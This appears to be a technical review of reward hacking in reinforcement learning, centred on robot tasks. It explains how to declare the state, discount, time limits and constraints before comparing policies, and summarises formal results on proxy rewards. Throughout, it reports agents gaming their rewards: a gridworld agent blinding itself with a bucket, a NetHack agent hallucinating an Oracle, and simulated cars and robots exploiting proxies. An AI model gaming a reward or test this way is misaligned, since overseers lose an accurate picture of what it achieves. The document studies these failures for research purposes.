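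In 2017, researchers at DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, the first set of environments built to test for such problems. Agents move on small grids and receive a reward during training. Each environment also computes a performance function, which measures what the designers want and is hidden from the agent. A high reward with low performance is evidence of reward hacking.

In one environment, the agent has to water tomatoes and earns reward for every tomato that appears watered. The performance function counts the tomatoes that really are watered. On one square, the agent puts a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered to it. An agent that stands there gets a high reward while the plants dry out. It resembles the cleaning robot described by Amodei and colleagues, which disables its own vision.

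The suite divides its environments into specification and robustness problems. In specification problems, such as the tomato task, the two scores differ. These problems include reward hacking, harmful side effects, resistance to being switched off, and misbehaviour when a supervisor is absent. The scores agree in robustness problems, where the agent has the right objective but must cope with difficulties such as changed conditions or an adversary.

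The researchers tested two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the environments satisfactorily. Better learning alone would not have helped in the specification problems, because a perfect maximiser of the tomato reward would also choose the bucket. An algorithm needs another source of information or caution to do well on both scores.

The suite's designers planted its exploits, so a good result is weak evidence that an agent will avoid exploits nobody has thought of. The method of comparing the reward with a separate measure also applies to robots, and current tests of robot reward models use a simulator's record of task success as that measure.

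### Exploits and inventions

An unexpected solution can also be a good one. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that went against what players learn from an early age. The move astonished commentators and players, some of whom thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place this move at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and the flipped brick at the other. They add that the flipped brick is still a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, since the algorithm found a new way to satisfy the reward, but it is a problem for someone who wants stacked bricks.

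They also say that there is no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. In clear cases, however, measuring the intended outcome separates them. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win under the rules of Go, and the program detected wins without error, so any legal way of winning was a real success. The height of the brick's underside was only a sign of a grasp, and looking at the gripper showed that it held nothing.

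When the designers' aim is less definite, the same behaviour can count as a failure or a useful solution. Box surfing is a failure if the purpose is to study strategies that could work in the real world, but the designers of a computer game might decide to keep it. The six-legged robot's upside-down gait is useless for carrying a load on its back, but it could be valuable if the robot's feet were damaged.

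Sometimes researchers have to work out how a solution functions before they can judge it. *AI Finds A Way* describes a program that the physicist Mario Krenn wrote in 2014 to search for arrangements of optical equipment in simulation. He expected the equipment he allowed to produce entanglement, a form of quantum correlation between particles, in at most nine dimensions, but the program found a ten-dimensional entangled state. This could have been a simulator error like those the hide-and-seek agents exploited. After several days of analysis, Krenn recognised a technique from an experiment of the early 1990s that nobody had connected with this kind of entanglement. He and his colleagues generalised it by hand, and other groups later confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

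The collection's 26 stories were chosen for being surprising, so they cannot show how often reward hacking happens, but they do show that it occurs across many kinds of algorithm and environment. The collection advises researchers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing, and one of its cases illustrates why. In the dungeon game NetHack, a standard task rewards an agent for standing next to the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. An agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained in 2024 succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more than expected. It had learned to stay on the first level and eat a monster that causes hallucinations. While the agent hallucinated, other monsters changed appearance at random, and the reward program accepted any that looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without finding this exploit.

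## Why state, reward, discount and constraints must be declared before policies are compared

Two engineers can run the same tests on two robot policies, agree on every measurement, and still disagree about which policy is better. If one of them gives more weight to speed, both may have calculated correctly. The claim that one policy is better is neither true nor false until someone fixes the terms of the comparison. A declared problem is a written statement of those terms: the state, observations, actions, reward, discount, the rule for ending an episode, and any constraints, which are limits on separately measured quantities such as contact force.

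A finding of reward hacking also depends on the state, reward, discount and constraints, because it requires comparing the policy before and after training, using both the proxy reward and the intended outcome.

Researchers gradually came to see the need to declare state, reward, discount and constraints before comparing policies. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes treated the problem of maximising a reward while keeping separate costs within limits. From 2017, experiments with simulated robots and video games showed how much results could depend on unstated time limits, random seeds and software defaults.

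### A fast policy and a careful one

The following example is invented. Two policies put a cup on a coaster, and the reward is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The fast policy succeeds in 80% of trials, always at step 20. The careful policy succeeds in 95% of trials, always at step 60. A policy's value is its average return, so with a discount of γ = 0.99 the two values are

0.80 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.654 for the fast policy

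0.95 × 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.520 for the careful policy

Raising the discount factor to 0.999 reverses the order:

| Discount factor γ | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.654 | 0.520 |
| 0.9957 | 0.734 | 0.734 |
| 0.999 | 0.784 | 0.895 |
| 1 (no discount) | 0.800 | 0.950 |

The two policies have equal value when γ⁴⁰ = 0.80/0.95, which gives γ ≈ 0.9957. The engineers already know exactly how both policies behave, so more trials would not settle which is better. They have not decided how large an increase in the success rate would justify a delay of 40 steps.

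Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the value of γ determines which policy training optimises for. Most papers omit γ from their symbol for the optimal policy, which wrongly suggests that a task has the same optimal policy at every discount. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, recount a 1966 result for problems with finitely many states and actions. The range of discount factors from 0 to 1 divides into a finite number of intervals, each with one policy that is optimal throughout. Above the last boundary, the same policy stays optimal as γ approaches 1. The cup example has only two policies to choose from and a single boundary, at 0.9957.

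Dewanto and Gallagher give two cases in which the task itself determines the discount. The reward may lose value over time, as money does, or something outside the robot's control may end the episode at random. If there is a 1% chance at every step that someone switches the arm off, then γ = 0.99 models the situation exactly. But γ = 0.99 would be a poor model if the chance depended on the arm's behaviour, for example because people switch off an arm that moves too fast. In many tasks neither case applies, and the discount is artificial.

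### Steps and seconds

The discount applies per step, so its effect depends on how long a step lasts. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards still carry substantial weight, at 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Those 100 steps last 2 seconds on a robot that receives 50 commands per second and 20 seconds on one that receives 5. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight gradually shrinks.

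Suppose the cup policies run at 5 commands per second, so the fast one takes 4 seconds and the careful one 12. If engineers raise the rate to 50 per second without changing the arm's motion, the policies need 200 and 600 steps, and at γ = 0.99 their values fall to 0.107 and 0.002. The fast policy's value was a quarter higher than the careful one's and is now almost 50 times as large. To keep the same discount per second, the engineers would have to raise γ to the tenth root of 0.99, about 0.999.

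The same problem arises when a policy outputs several commands per decision. If it issues ten commands per decision and the training program discounts once per decision, a reward loses weight ten times more slowly than it would with a discount per command. The problem declaration must therefore include the control rate and the unit to which the discount applies.

### One discount for evaluation

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recommends that researchers report both the discount or discounts they used in training and the one they used for evaluation. Training discounts may differ between methods, but all the methods under comparison must share the same evaluation discount. Castro argues that running one algorithm with two discount factors produces two policies, and it is unclear which is better because each is optimal only for its own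 discount.

Suppose one team trains the fast cup policy with γ = 0.99, another trains the careful policy with γ = 0.999, and each reports the value under its own discount. The fast policy's value is 0.654 and the careful policy's is 0.895, but the gap reflects both the arm's behaviour and the choice of discount. When both policies are evaluated at 0.99, the fast one scores higher; at 0.999 the careful one does, but by less than the reported gap.

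Researchers who train on Atari games mostly follow the rule without stating it. They train with a discount but report the plain sum of rewards per game, which is an evaluation discount of 1. Castro notes that this differs from what the algorithms optimise. He thinks the mismatch may be useful as a kind of test but deserves more thought than it gets.

The gap is common in simulated robotics too. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) notes that many tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, last 1,000 steps, while the usual training discount of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100. Raising the discount to 0.999 would match the two, but the paper reports that this rarely works well. One possible reason is that estimates of more distant rewards are noisier. The paper also points out that widely used programs omit part of the discounting that the policy gradient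 formula requires. The training discount stated in a paper may therefore not describe exactly what the program optimised, which is another reason to fix the evaluation separately.

One objection is that the discount is only a tuning parameter, like the learning rate, so it doesn't belong in the definition of a problem. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) provide evidence for this view in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*. They studied temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each state from the reward received and the estimate for the next state. In small, randomly generated grid worlds, training with a lower discount than the one in the task definition brought the estimates closer to the true values when data were scarce.

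Their explanation is that lowering the discount from γₑ to γ has the same effect as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty on the square of the estimated values, with weight

(γₑ − γ) / 2γ

provided one also rescales the rewards and the learning rate. For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 the weight is 0.05. The penalty restrains large estimates that rest on little data, much as standard methods in statistics do.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) also supports the objection for tasks that never end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. They recommend ranking policies in these tasks by average reward per step. Weighting each state's discounted value by how often the policy visits that state also gives this ranking, whatever the discount factor below 1, so the discount in that calculation is just a setting of the algorithm.

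Both papers, however, use a fixed standard of evaluation. Amit and colleagues judged the estimates in these grid worlds against values at a discount of 0.99, whatever discount they had trained with, and Naik and colleagues judge policies by average reward. An engineer can tune the training discount freely once something else defines success, as Castro's rule also allows. Naik and colleagues warn that for common algorithms, which pick the action with the highest estimated discounted value, the discount "actually changes the problem being solved". In their example, one action earns 1 immediately and another earns 2 after five steps. Raising the discount factor far enough switches the preferred action from the first to the second.

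Naik and colleagues also point out that one policy may have a higher value than another from some states and a lower value from others. The fast cup policy might do better when the cup stands close to the coaster, and the careful one when it stands far away. In theory some policy is best from every state, but a neural network of limited size usually cannot represent it. Tasks with episodes avoid this problem because one can average over the starting states, but the result then depends on how often each starting state occurs, so the declaration must also specify those frequencies.

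### How the episode ends

The reward for keeping the cup near the coaster, which encouraged the arm to hover, shows how the discount and the ending interact. If it pays 0.1 per step, and putting the cup down pays 1 and ends the episode, hovering indefinitely earns

0.1 / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the discounted return from hovering is 10, against 1 for finishing at once, so hovering is the better policy. At γ = 0.8, hovering returns only 0.5, so finishing is better. The ranking reverses at γ = 0.9. Designers who tested this reward at γ = 0.8 would see nothing wrong with it. If a colleague then raised γ above 0.9 so that the arm could learn a longer task, the same reward would favour hovering.

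The rule for ending the episode matters as much as the discount. With a limit of 60 steps and γ = 0.99, hovering earns about 4.5, still more than the 1 for putting the cup down. If putting the cup down does not end the episode, and a cup on the coaster keeps earning 0.1 per step, finishing adds 1 to the reward from hovering and the incentive to delay disappears. Replacing the 0.1 with a potential-based bonus would also remove that incentive.

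Simulated robots have behaved similarly. In *Hopper*, a standard MuJoCo task, a one-legged robot earns a reward for moving forward and a bonus for every step it stays upright. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, found that one algorithm, DDPG, learned simply to survive until the 1,000-step limit, for a return of about 1,000. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a robot trained with another algorithm, PPO, and no discount also actively stayed in place and collected at least the bonus.

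Pardo and colleagues distinguish two uses of a time limit. It can be part of the task, as when a robot must cover as much ground as possible in a fixed time. Or it can be used only in training, when researchers want the robot to keep going indefinitely but restart it often so that it experiences varied situations.

When a time limit is part of the task, the best action can depend on the time left. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent starts in state A, where waiting gives no reward. It can jump to state B for a reward of 1, but each step spent in B gives a reward of -1, and the agent cannot leave. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot learn this policy, because the last step looks the same as every other, so the best it can do is stay in A. Adding the remaining time to the agent's observations fixes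 this, and it improved PPO's results on many of the 19 simulated control tasks they tried.

Given a clock and a limit of 300 steps, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. If the task is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, this is a good solution. If the designers want the robot to hop indefinitely and use the limit only for training, the dive exploits the training setup, since the robot would fall if the simulation continued. Whether the dive counts as success or reward hacking therefore depends on whether the time limit is declared as part of the task.

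When the limit is only a convenience, the training program has to treat it differently from a real ending. After an ordinary step, many algorithms set the value of the previous state towards

r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward and V(s′) is the current estimate of what the next state is worth. When an episode really ends, for instance because the robot falls, nothing more can follow and the target is just r. Pardo and colleagues recommend keeping the γV(s′) term when only the clock has stopped the episode. With this change, a hopper trained in episodes of 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In the cup task, the difference arises when time runs out while the gripper holds the cup just above the coaster. A program that treats the timeout as an ending records that position as worthless, while one that keeps the extra term records it as nearly a success.

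In a small grid, reaching one goal earned a reward of 50 and reaching another earned 20. Each step subtracted 1, and the agent had at most three steps. Three ways of handling this time limit led to three different behaviours. An agent that could observe the time remaining went for the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stayed put. An agent without that information headed for the nearest goal even when it was out of reach. An agent trained to count rewards beyond the time limit went for the goal worth 50.

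### What the policy observes

A simulator can give a policy all, some or none of the physical state. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) follow common practice and call the observations the state, although in many of their test environments the observations omit part of MuJoCo's internal state. They justify this by experience that the observed part is enough to control the simulated robots. This is reasonable if every method being compared observes the same part. If one policy reads a cup's exact position from the simulator and another has to find the cup in a camera image, the difference between their success rates reflects the difficulty of locating the cup as well as the quality of the training. Only the policy that uses the camera could run on a real table without extra sensors.

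Memory matters for the same reason. Castro notes that when observations show only part of the state, a policy that responds to the current observation alone is generally not optimal. A policy that remembers the last few images can work out where the cup is while the gripper hides it. Comparing it with a policy that sees one image at a time is a legitimate way to test the value of memory, but a misleading way to compare two rewards.

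Success also needs a definition. Suppose the fast policy puts the cup on the coaster in 80 of 100 trials, but in 10 of those it knocks it off as the arm withdraws. The success rate is 80% if the cup only has to be on the coaster at some moment, and 70% if it has to be there at the end. If the program ended each episode at the first moment of success, the engineers would never see the withdrawal, and the policy would get no training in it.

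A reward for having succeeded at some earlier moment breaks the Markov assumption, because it depends on the past. Two situations with the cup lying on its side look identical, but in one of them the cup stood on the coaster a second ago. The designers can restore the assumption by adding a record of earlier success to the state, as Pardo and colleagues did with the remaining time.

### Penalties and limits on force

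Many requirements for a robot are limits rather than goals. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that robot arms almost always have constraints on where they may move or on the speed and acceleration of their joints. A constrained Markov decision process represents such limits by adding one or more cost functions to the usual definition. Each assigns a cost to every step, in the same way as the reward function assigns a reward. As Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, set it out, the task is then to

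maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the average return of policy π, J_C(π) is its average total cost and d is the limit. Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, follows this pattern. Reaching a goal earns reward, while contact with hazards adds to a separate cost.

Suppose the fast cup policy exceeds a limit on contact force in 12% of trials and the careful one in 2%. Designers who want to keep a single score can subtract a penalty λ for each trial with a violation. If γ = 0.99 and they do not discount the violations, the scores are

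0.654 − 0.12λ for the fast policy

0.520 − 0.02λ for the careful policy

The fast policy still scores higher for any penalty below about 1.35, including a penalty of 1, which cancels the reward for a successful placement. A constraint that allows violations in at most 5% of trials excludes the fast policy regardless of its speed.

The penalty the designers need also depends on how they discount. At γ = 0.98 the threshold rises to about 2.5, and at γ = 0.999 the careful policy wins without any penalty. The threshold at γ = 0.99 becomes 1.54 if the designers discount violations like rewards, as Zhao and colleagues' definition does, and the violation happens when the cup touches down. A penalty above about 26 is too high, because it makes the careful policy's score negative and an arm that never moves scores better. Under the constraint, the motionless arm is acceptable but earns nothing, so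 the careful policy remains the best choice.

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty automatically during training. The algorithm maximises

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and changes λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, according to the violations. When the cost is above the limit λ rises, and when the cost is below it λ falls, though never below zero. In the cup example the limit d is 0.05. Suppose that λ starts at 0, that after each round it changes by the violation rate minus 0.05, and that training always finds the better of the two policies. The fast policy wins at first, and each round with it adds 0.07. After 20 rounds λ is 1.40, so the careful policy takes over, and each round with that policy subtracts 0.03. Two rounds later λ is 1.34 and the fast policy is back.

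In the long run, training uses the fast policy in 30% of rounds, so the average violation rate is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2% = 5%, exactly at the limit. If the limit applies to the average over all trials, choosing the fast policy at random in 30% of them is the best solution available, with a value of about 0.56. But this solution breaks the limit if it applies to every policy the robot runs, because the arm exceeds the force limit in 12% of the fast policy's trials. "At most 5% violations" is therefore incomplete until the designers say whether it applies to the average over all trials or to each policy.

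Averaging within an episode can hide even more. A limit of 5 newtons on the average force over 60 steps permits a total of 300. An arm could press with 2 newtons for 59 steps, strike the cup once with 180 newtons, and still meet the limit with a total of 298. A limit of 20 newtons at every step would rule this out. Zhao and colleagues argue that many important limits apply at every step. For example, a robot holding a glass must let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, and one mistake is irreversible. Meeting a limit at every step also guarantees a corresponding limit on the total, but the reverse is not true.

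Their method tracks the highest cost so far in the episode and counts only increases in that maximum. If the arm presses with 3, 8, 5 and 10 newtons, the increases are 3, 5, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 10. An algorithm designed to limit a total can therefore limit a maximum. The state has to include the running maximum, since otherwise the same push would have different costs in situations that look identical. The method's guarantees apply to expected costs. Zhao and colleagues say that no method can guarantee hard per-step limits during training without prior knowledge of how the robot and its surroundings respond.

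### Aims that no single reward can express

A limit on violations raises the question of whether a single, well-chosen reward could always express what designers want. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for rewards that satisfy the Markov assumption. They considered aims stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They proved that such rewards can express many aims of each type, but not all. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists.

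*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of the instruction "always go in the same direction". Always going left is acceptable, and so is always going right, but changing direction is not. A reward determines the best actions in each state, and any policy that uses only those actions is optimal. If left and right are both among the best actions everywhere, a policy that zigzags between them is also optimal. An equivalent instruction for a robot with two arms might be to lay the table with either arm but not to switch. The designers can express this by adding the arm the robot used first to the state and penalising any use of the other arm.

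For the same reason, no Markov reward can make a random policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the only optimal one. This is also how penalties differ from constraints in the cup example. At the threshold penalty of about 1.35, the fast policy, the careful policy and every random mixture of the two have the same score. No fixed penalty makes the mixture that uses the fast policy 30% of the time the only optimal policy, but the 5% limit on the average does.

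*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the only acceptable policy takes different actions in two states, left and right. An agent that starts on the left and takes the acceptable action there never reaches the right state, so the acceptable policy earns the same return under every reward as a policy that differs only on the right. Whether this counts as a failure of rewards depends on what an aim is. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce over time, and these two policies produce the same outcomes.

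Designers may care how policies differ in situations they never tested. Suppose two cup policies behave identically in every test, but one would keep moving if a child reached across the table. If no test episode includes a child, no reward can distinguish the policies, so the designers have to include such situations among the starting states or in the way episodes unfold.

### Different problems under one name

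Researchers often identify a problem by the name of a benchmark, a standard task on which many groups test their algorithms. Henderson and colleagues showed that using the same named benchmark does not guarantee similar results. They ran three public programs for the same algorithm, TRPO, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with the same network size and settings, and got average final returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. In another test, they ran one program ten times and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' results differed by a statistically significant amount.

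The choice of task can also reverse a ranking. DDPG averaged a return of 5,037 on HalfCheetah, against 1,255 for TRPO, but on Hopper TRPO led by 2,965 to 1,632. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 cannot change which policy is best, but Henderson and colleagues found that rescaling rewards had large and inconsistent effects on what DDPG learned. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when they multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01.

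A policy can also earn a high return through the wrong behaviour. In Swimmer, a simulated body moves through a fluid, and one that curls up and flails without swimming properly can earn about 130. Three of the four algorithms that Henderson and colleagues tested averaged less than that, at 31, 50 and 107. A reader who saw only a rising curve of returns could conclude that the robot was learning to swim. Henderson and colleagues therefore advise researchers to show videos of the learned behaviour along with the returns.

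Castro's evidence for the gap between a formal problem and its implementation comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. Programs usually repeat each action for four frames and show the agent the last four processed images together. Changing either number greatly affects the performance of DQN, a standard algorithm. In games with several lives, programs can end the episode when the player loses a life or when the game is over. This setting also has a large effect, but two popular software libraries end the episode at a lost life by default and two others do not. Researchers who accept the defaults may therefore be solving different problems under the same name.

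Many programs clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent receives 1 whether the original reward was 1 or 1,000. In a comparison of DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, their ranking depended on which games were chosen. Castro recommends stating how each part of the program corresponds to the formal problem and analysing results game by game instead of relying on an overall average.

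Atari experiments do not measure how large these effects are for robot policies, but most of the settings have counterparts in robotics. Repeating an action for several frames is like lowering the control rate, and ending an episode when a life is lost is like ending it when the arm drops the cup. Henderson and colleagues' results, which come from simulated bodies, make it likely that such details matter for robot policies too.

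Less convincingly, Castro recommends benchmarks that people developed independently of reinforcement learning, such as games that professionals designed for human players. He does so partly to avoid faulty rewards, but his example of one, the boat race reported by OpenAI, comes from a game that was itself made for human players and had its own score. Using an independent benchmark may prevent researchers from adapting a task to suit their algorithm, but it doesn't make the score a good measure of what they want.

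### A declaration for the cup task

For the invented cup task, a declaration could be this short:

- **State and observations:** The simulator tracks the full physical state. Every policy receives the current and previous images from two cameras, the angles of the joints and the time remaining, but not the cup's exact position.
- **Actions:** The policy moves the gripper or opens and closes it, with five commands per second.
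- **Starting states:** The cup stands upright at a random point within 30 centimetres of the coaster.
- **Episode end:** The episode ends when the gripper has released the cup and moved 10 centimetres away, or after 100 steps. The time limit is part of the task.
- **Reward:** The policy earns 1 if the cup is upright on the coaster when the episode ends, and 0 otherwise.
- **Discount:** Teams may train with any discount. Evaluation uses 0.999 per command.
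- **Constraint:** Each policy may exceed 20 newtons of contact force in at most 5% of its trials.
- **Testing:** Each team trains with five random seeds, tests every resulting policy in 200 trials and publishes videos.

If the fast and careful policies finish at steps 20 and 60 with the success and violation rates given earlier, the careful policy is better under this declaration. The fast policy violates the constraint, and would have the lower value even without the constraint. Anyone who disagrees can point to the line of the declaration they would change. Whether the fast policy is caught also depends on the number of trials. In 20 trials, it would have at most one violation, and so pass the 5% limit, about 29% of the time. In 200 trials, it would almost never pass.

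A declaration can help readers notice a bad proxy reward, but it cannot fix the reward. Suppose the team moves to a real table and changes the reward line to "1 if the detector on the low camera reports a cup on the coaster". A careful reader can spot the risk of the false positive described earlier and ask for a separate measurement from above. Without that measurement, a policy that learns to leave the cup in front of the coaster can satisfy every line of the declaration and still rank first in the comparison.

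## Formal results on when a proxy reward fails, 2017–2025

From 2017, several groups studied mathematically how far a policy that maximises a declared proxy reward will fall short of what the designers want. They represent the intended outcome by a second reward function, the true reward, which the training algorithm never receives. Most of the proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and the experiments use grid worlds, simulated traffic, simulated patients and language models rather than robot arms.

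### A written reward as evidence

Designers check a reward in the settings they expect, so the reward they write says little about their wishes in other settings. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat a written reward as evidence about the true reward, not as its definition. They assume that designers are more likely to write a given proxy if a policy trained on it does well by the true reward in the setting they had in mind:

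P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(kV)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", V is that policy's average true return in the training setting, and k measures how reliable the designers are. For k = 3, designers are about 20 times as likely to write a proxy with V = 1 as one with V = 0. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate true reward, given the proxy they wrote.

Suppose the designers reward a robot arm for putting a cup on a coaster and test it on an otherwise empty table. The true reward might match the written one, or it might also subtract 10 for carrying the cup over a laptop. Both candidates fit the written reward equally well on the empty table, so if they were equally likely before the test, they still are. When a laptop appears, a planner can score each route by the lower of its rewards under the two candidates and choose the route with the highest score, which goes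 round the laptop.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid called Lavaland, where an agent has to reach a target and stay off the grass. The training map had no lava, but 5% of the test map was lava. In their example, an agent that maximised the written reward went through the lava, while one that combined inference with worst-case planning went around it. Another version modelled reward hacking with two sensors whose terrain readings agreed during training. In the test, lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The worst-case planner went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

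The method, like every other method tested, did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had never seen lava and could mistake it for the target. A robot with a learned success detector is closer to this version than to the simple ones. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it requires solving a planning problem during inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. A robot arm that worked this way might avoid touching a new kind of cup.

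### Two rewards that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect proxy is safe to maximise. They call two rewards hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy may still rank two policies equally when the true reward ranks one higher.

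In an invented example with three policies, one places a cup carefully on a coaster, one slams it down and chips it, and one leaves it where it is. Proxy A uses an inspection camera and rewards only an undamaged cup on the coaster. Proxy B uses a detector that misses chips, and it gives more reward for speed.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
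| Rough | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over these three policies, proxy B is hackable because it reverses the true reward's ordering of the careful and rough policies. Proxy A is unhackable because its only departure from the true ordering is a tie between the rough and idle policies.

Proxy A becomes hackable if a policy may choose at random. A policy that is careful in 30% of attempts and idle in the rest averages 0.3 on both proxy A and the true reward. The rough policy averages 0 on proxy A and 0.5 on the true reward. Moving from the rough policy to the random one therefore raises proxy A and lowers the true reward. The same applies to any reward that records only success or failure when the designers also care how the robot fails.

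The general proof uses visit frequencies, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is a linear function of the frequencies. In the cup example, each attempt involves a single choice, so the frequencies are the shares of careful, rough and idle attempts. The three policies form the corners of a triangle, and random mixtures of them fill the rest.

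On this triangle, every non-constant reward has straight, parallel contour lines along which the return stays the same. If the contours of two rewards cross at a point inside the triangle, they divide the area around it into four wedges. In two of the wedges, the returns are both higher or both lower than at the point. In the other two, one return is higher and the other is lower, so the rewards are hackable. The contours always cross unless they are parallel or one reward is constant. Rewards with parallel contours are not hackable only if both returns rise in the same direction, because then the rewards rank all policies identically.

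Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any finite decision process, if two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies, then either they are equivalent, meaning that they rank every policy alike, or one of them gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping in a task that never ends produces equivalent rewards, so it is safe. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not remove the problem. Both sets still contain small regions where, for any other pair of rewards, one policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another.

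A finite set of policies has gaps, and the contours can rotate through a gap without reversing any pair. Useful unhackable proxies therefore exist, such as proxy A in the case of three policies. Two policies are not enough, although the theorem as printed requires only two with different visit frequencies. If the two differ in true reward, a proxy can only rank them the same way, tie them or reverse them. Three policies are enough if their visit frequencies do not lie on one line.

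An engineer choosing among ten saved versions of a robot policy is choosing from a finite set, but the training run that produced them searched a continuous range of network weights. The theorem does not formally cover continuous robot states or network policies. Similar disagreements are likely in those settings, because return is still linear in visit frequencies.

A pair of proxy and true rewards can also be hackable even if training would never find the harmful change. The definition is symmetric, so a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward can make the pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that happens to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition arguably too strict and leave it to experiments to determine how often hacking occurs.

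### Larger networks and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the number of network weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

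| Kind of flaw | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different quantity stands in for the intended one | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right quantity, measured in only part of the environment | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One traffic proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short journeys. A self-driving car controlled by a small network joined the motorway and slightly slowed the other traffic, but one controlled by a larger network stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because the cars already on the motorway, which far outnumbered the stopped car, no longer had to slow down. Average journey time also rose, because the stopped car never completed its journey.

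Factors other than network size also lowered the true reward. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More frequent COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy with the wrong weights first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the summary of results does not count this among the five drops. Some Riverraid agents also found a simulator bug that kept their plane stationary at the start of the level, where it survived without shooting.

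Robot engineers make similar changes when they adopt a larger network, a finer control scheme or a better camera. These results are a reason to measure the intended outcome again after each upgrade, even if the reward has not changed. The results do not show how often robot rewards fail, because the researchers chose the nine proxies to be flawed and none of the environments involves physical manipulation.

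### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the same geometry of visit frequencies to explain the typical rise and fall in the true reward. They approximate training as steepest ascent, which changes the frequencies in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the set of possible frequencies, this direction also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. At the edge of the set, the ascent has to follow the edge, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

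Suppose the cup policy starts with 60% idle, 30% careful and 10% rough attempts, and training maximises proxy B. The direction of steepest increase in the proxy replaces idle attempts with rough ones and leaves the careful share unchanged. Once no idle attempts remain, the proxy can rise further only if rough attempts replace careful ones.

| Stage | Idle | Careful | Rough | Proxy B | True reward |
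|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| No idle attempts left | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

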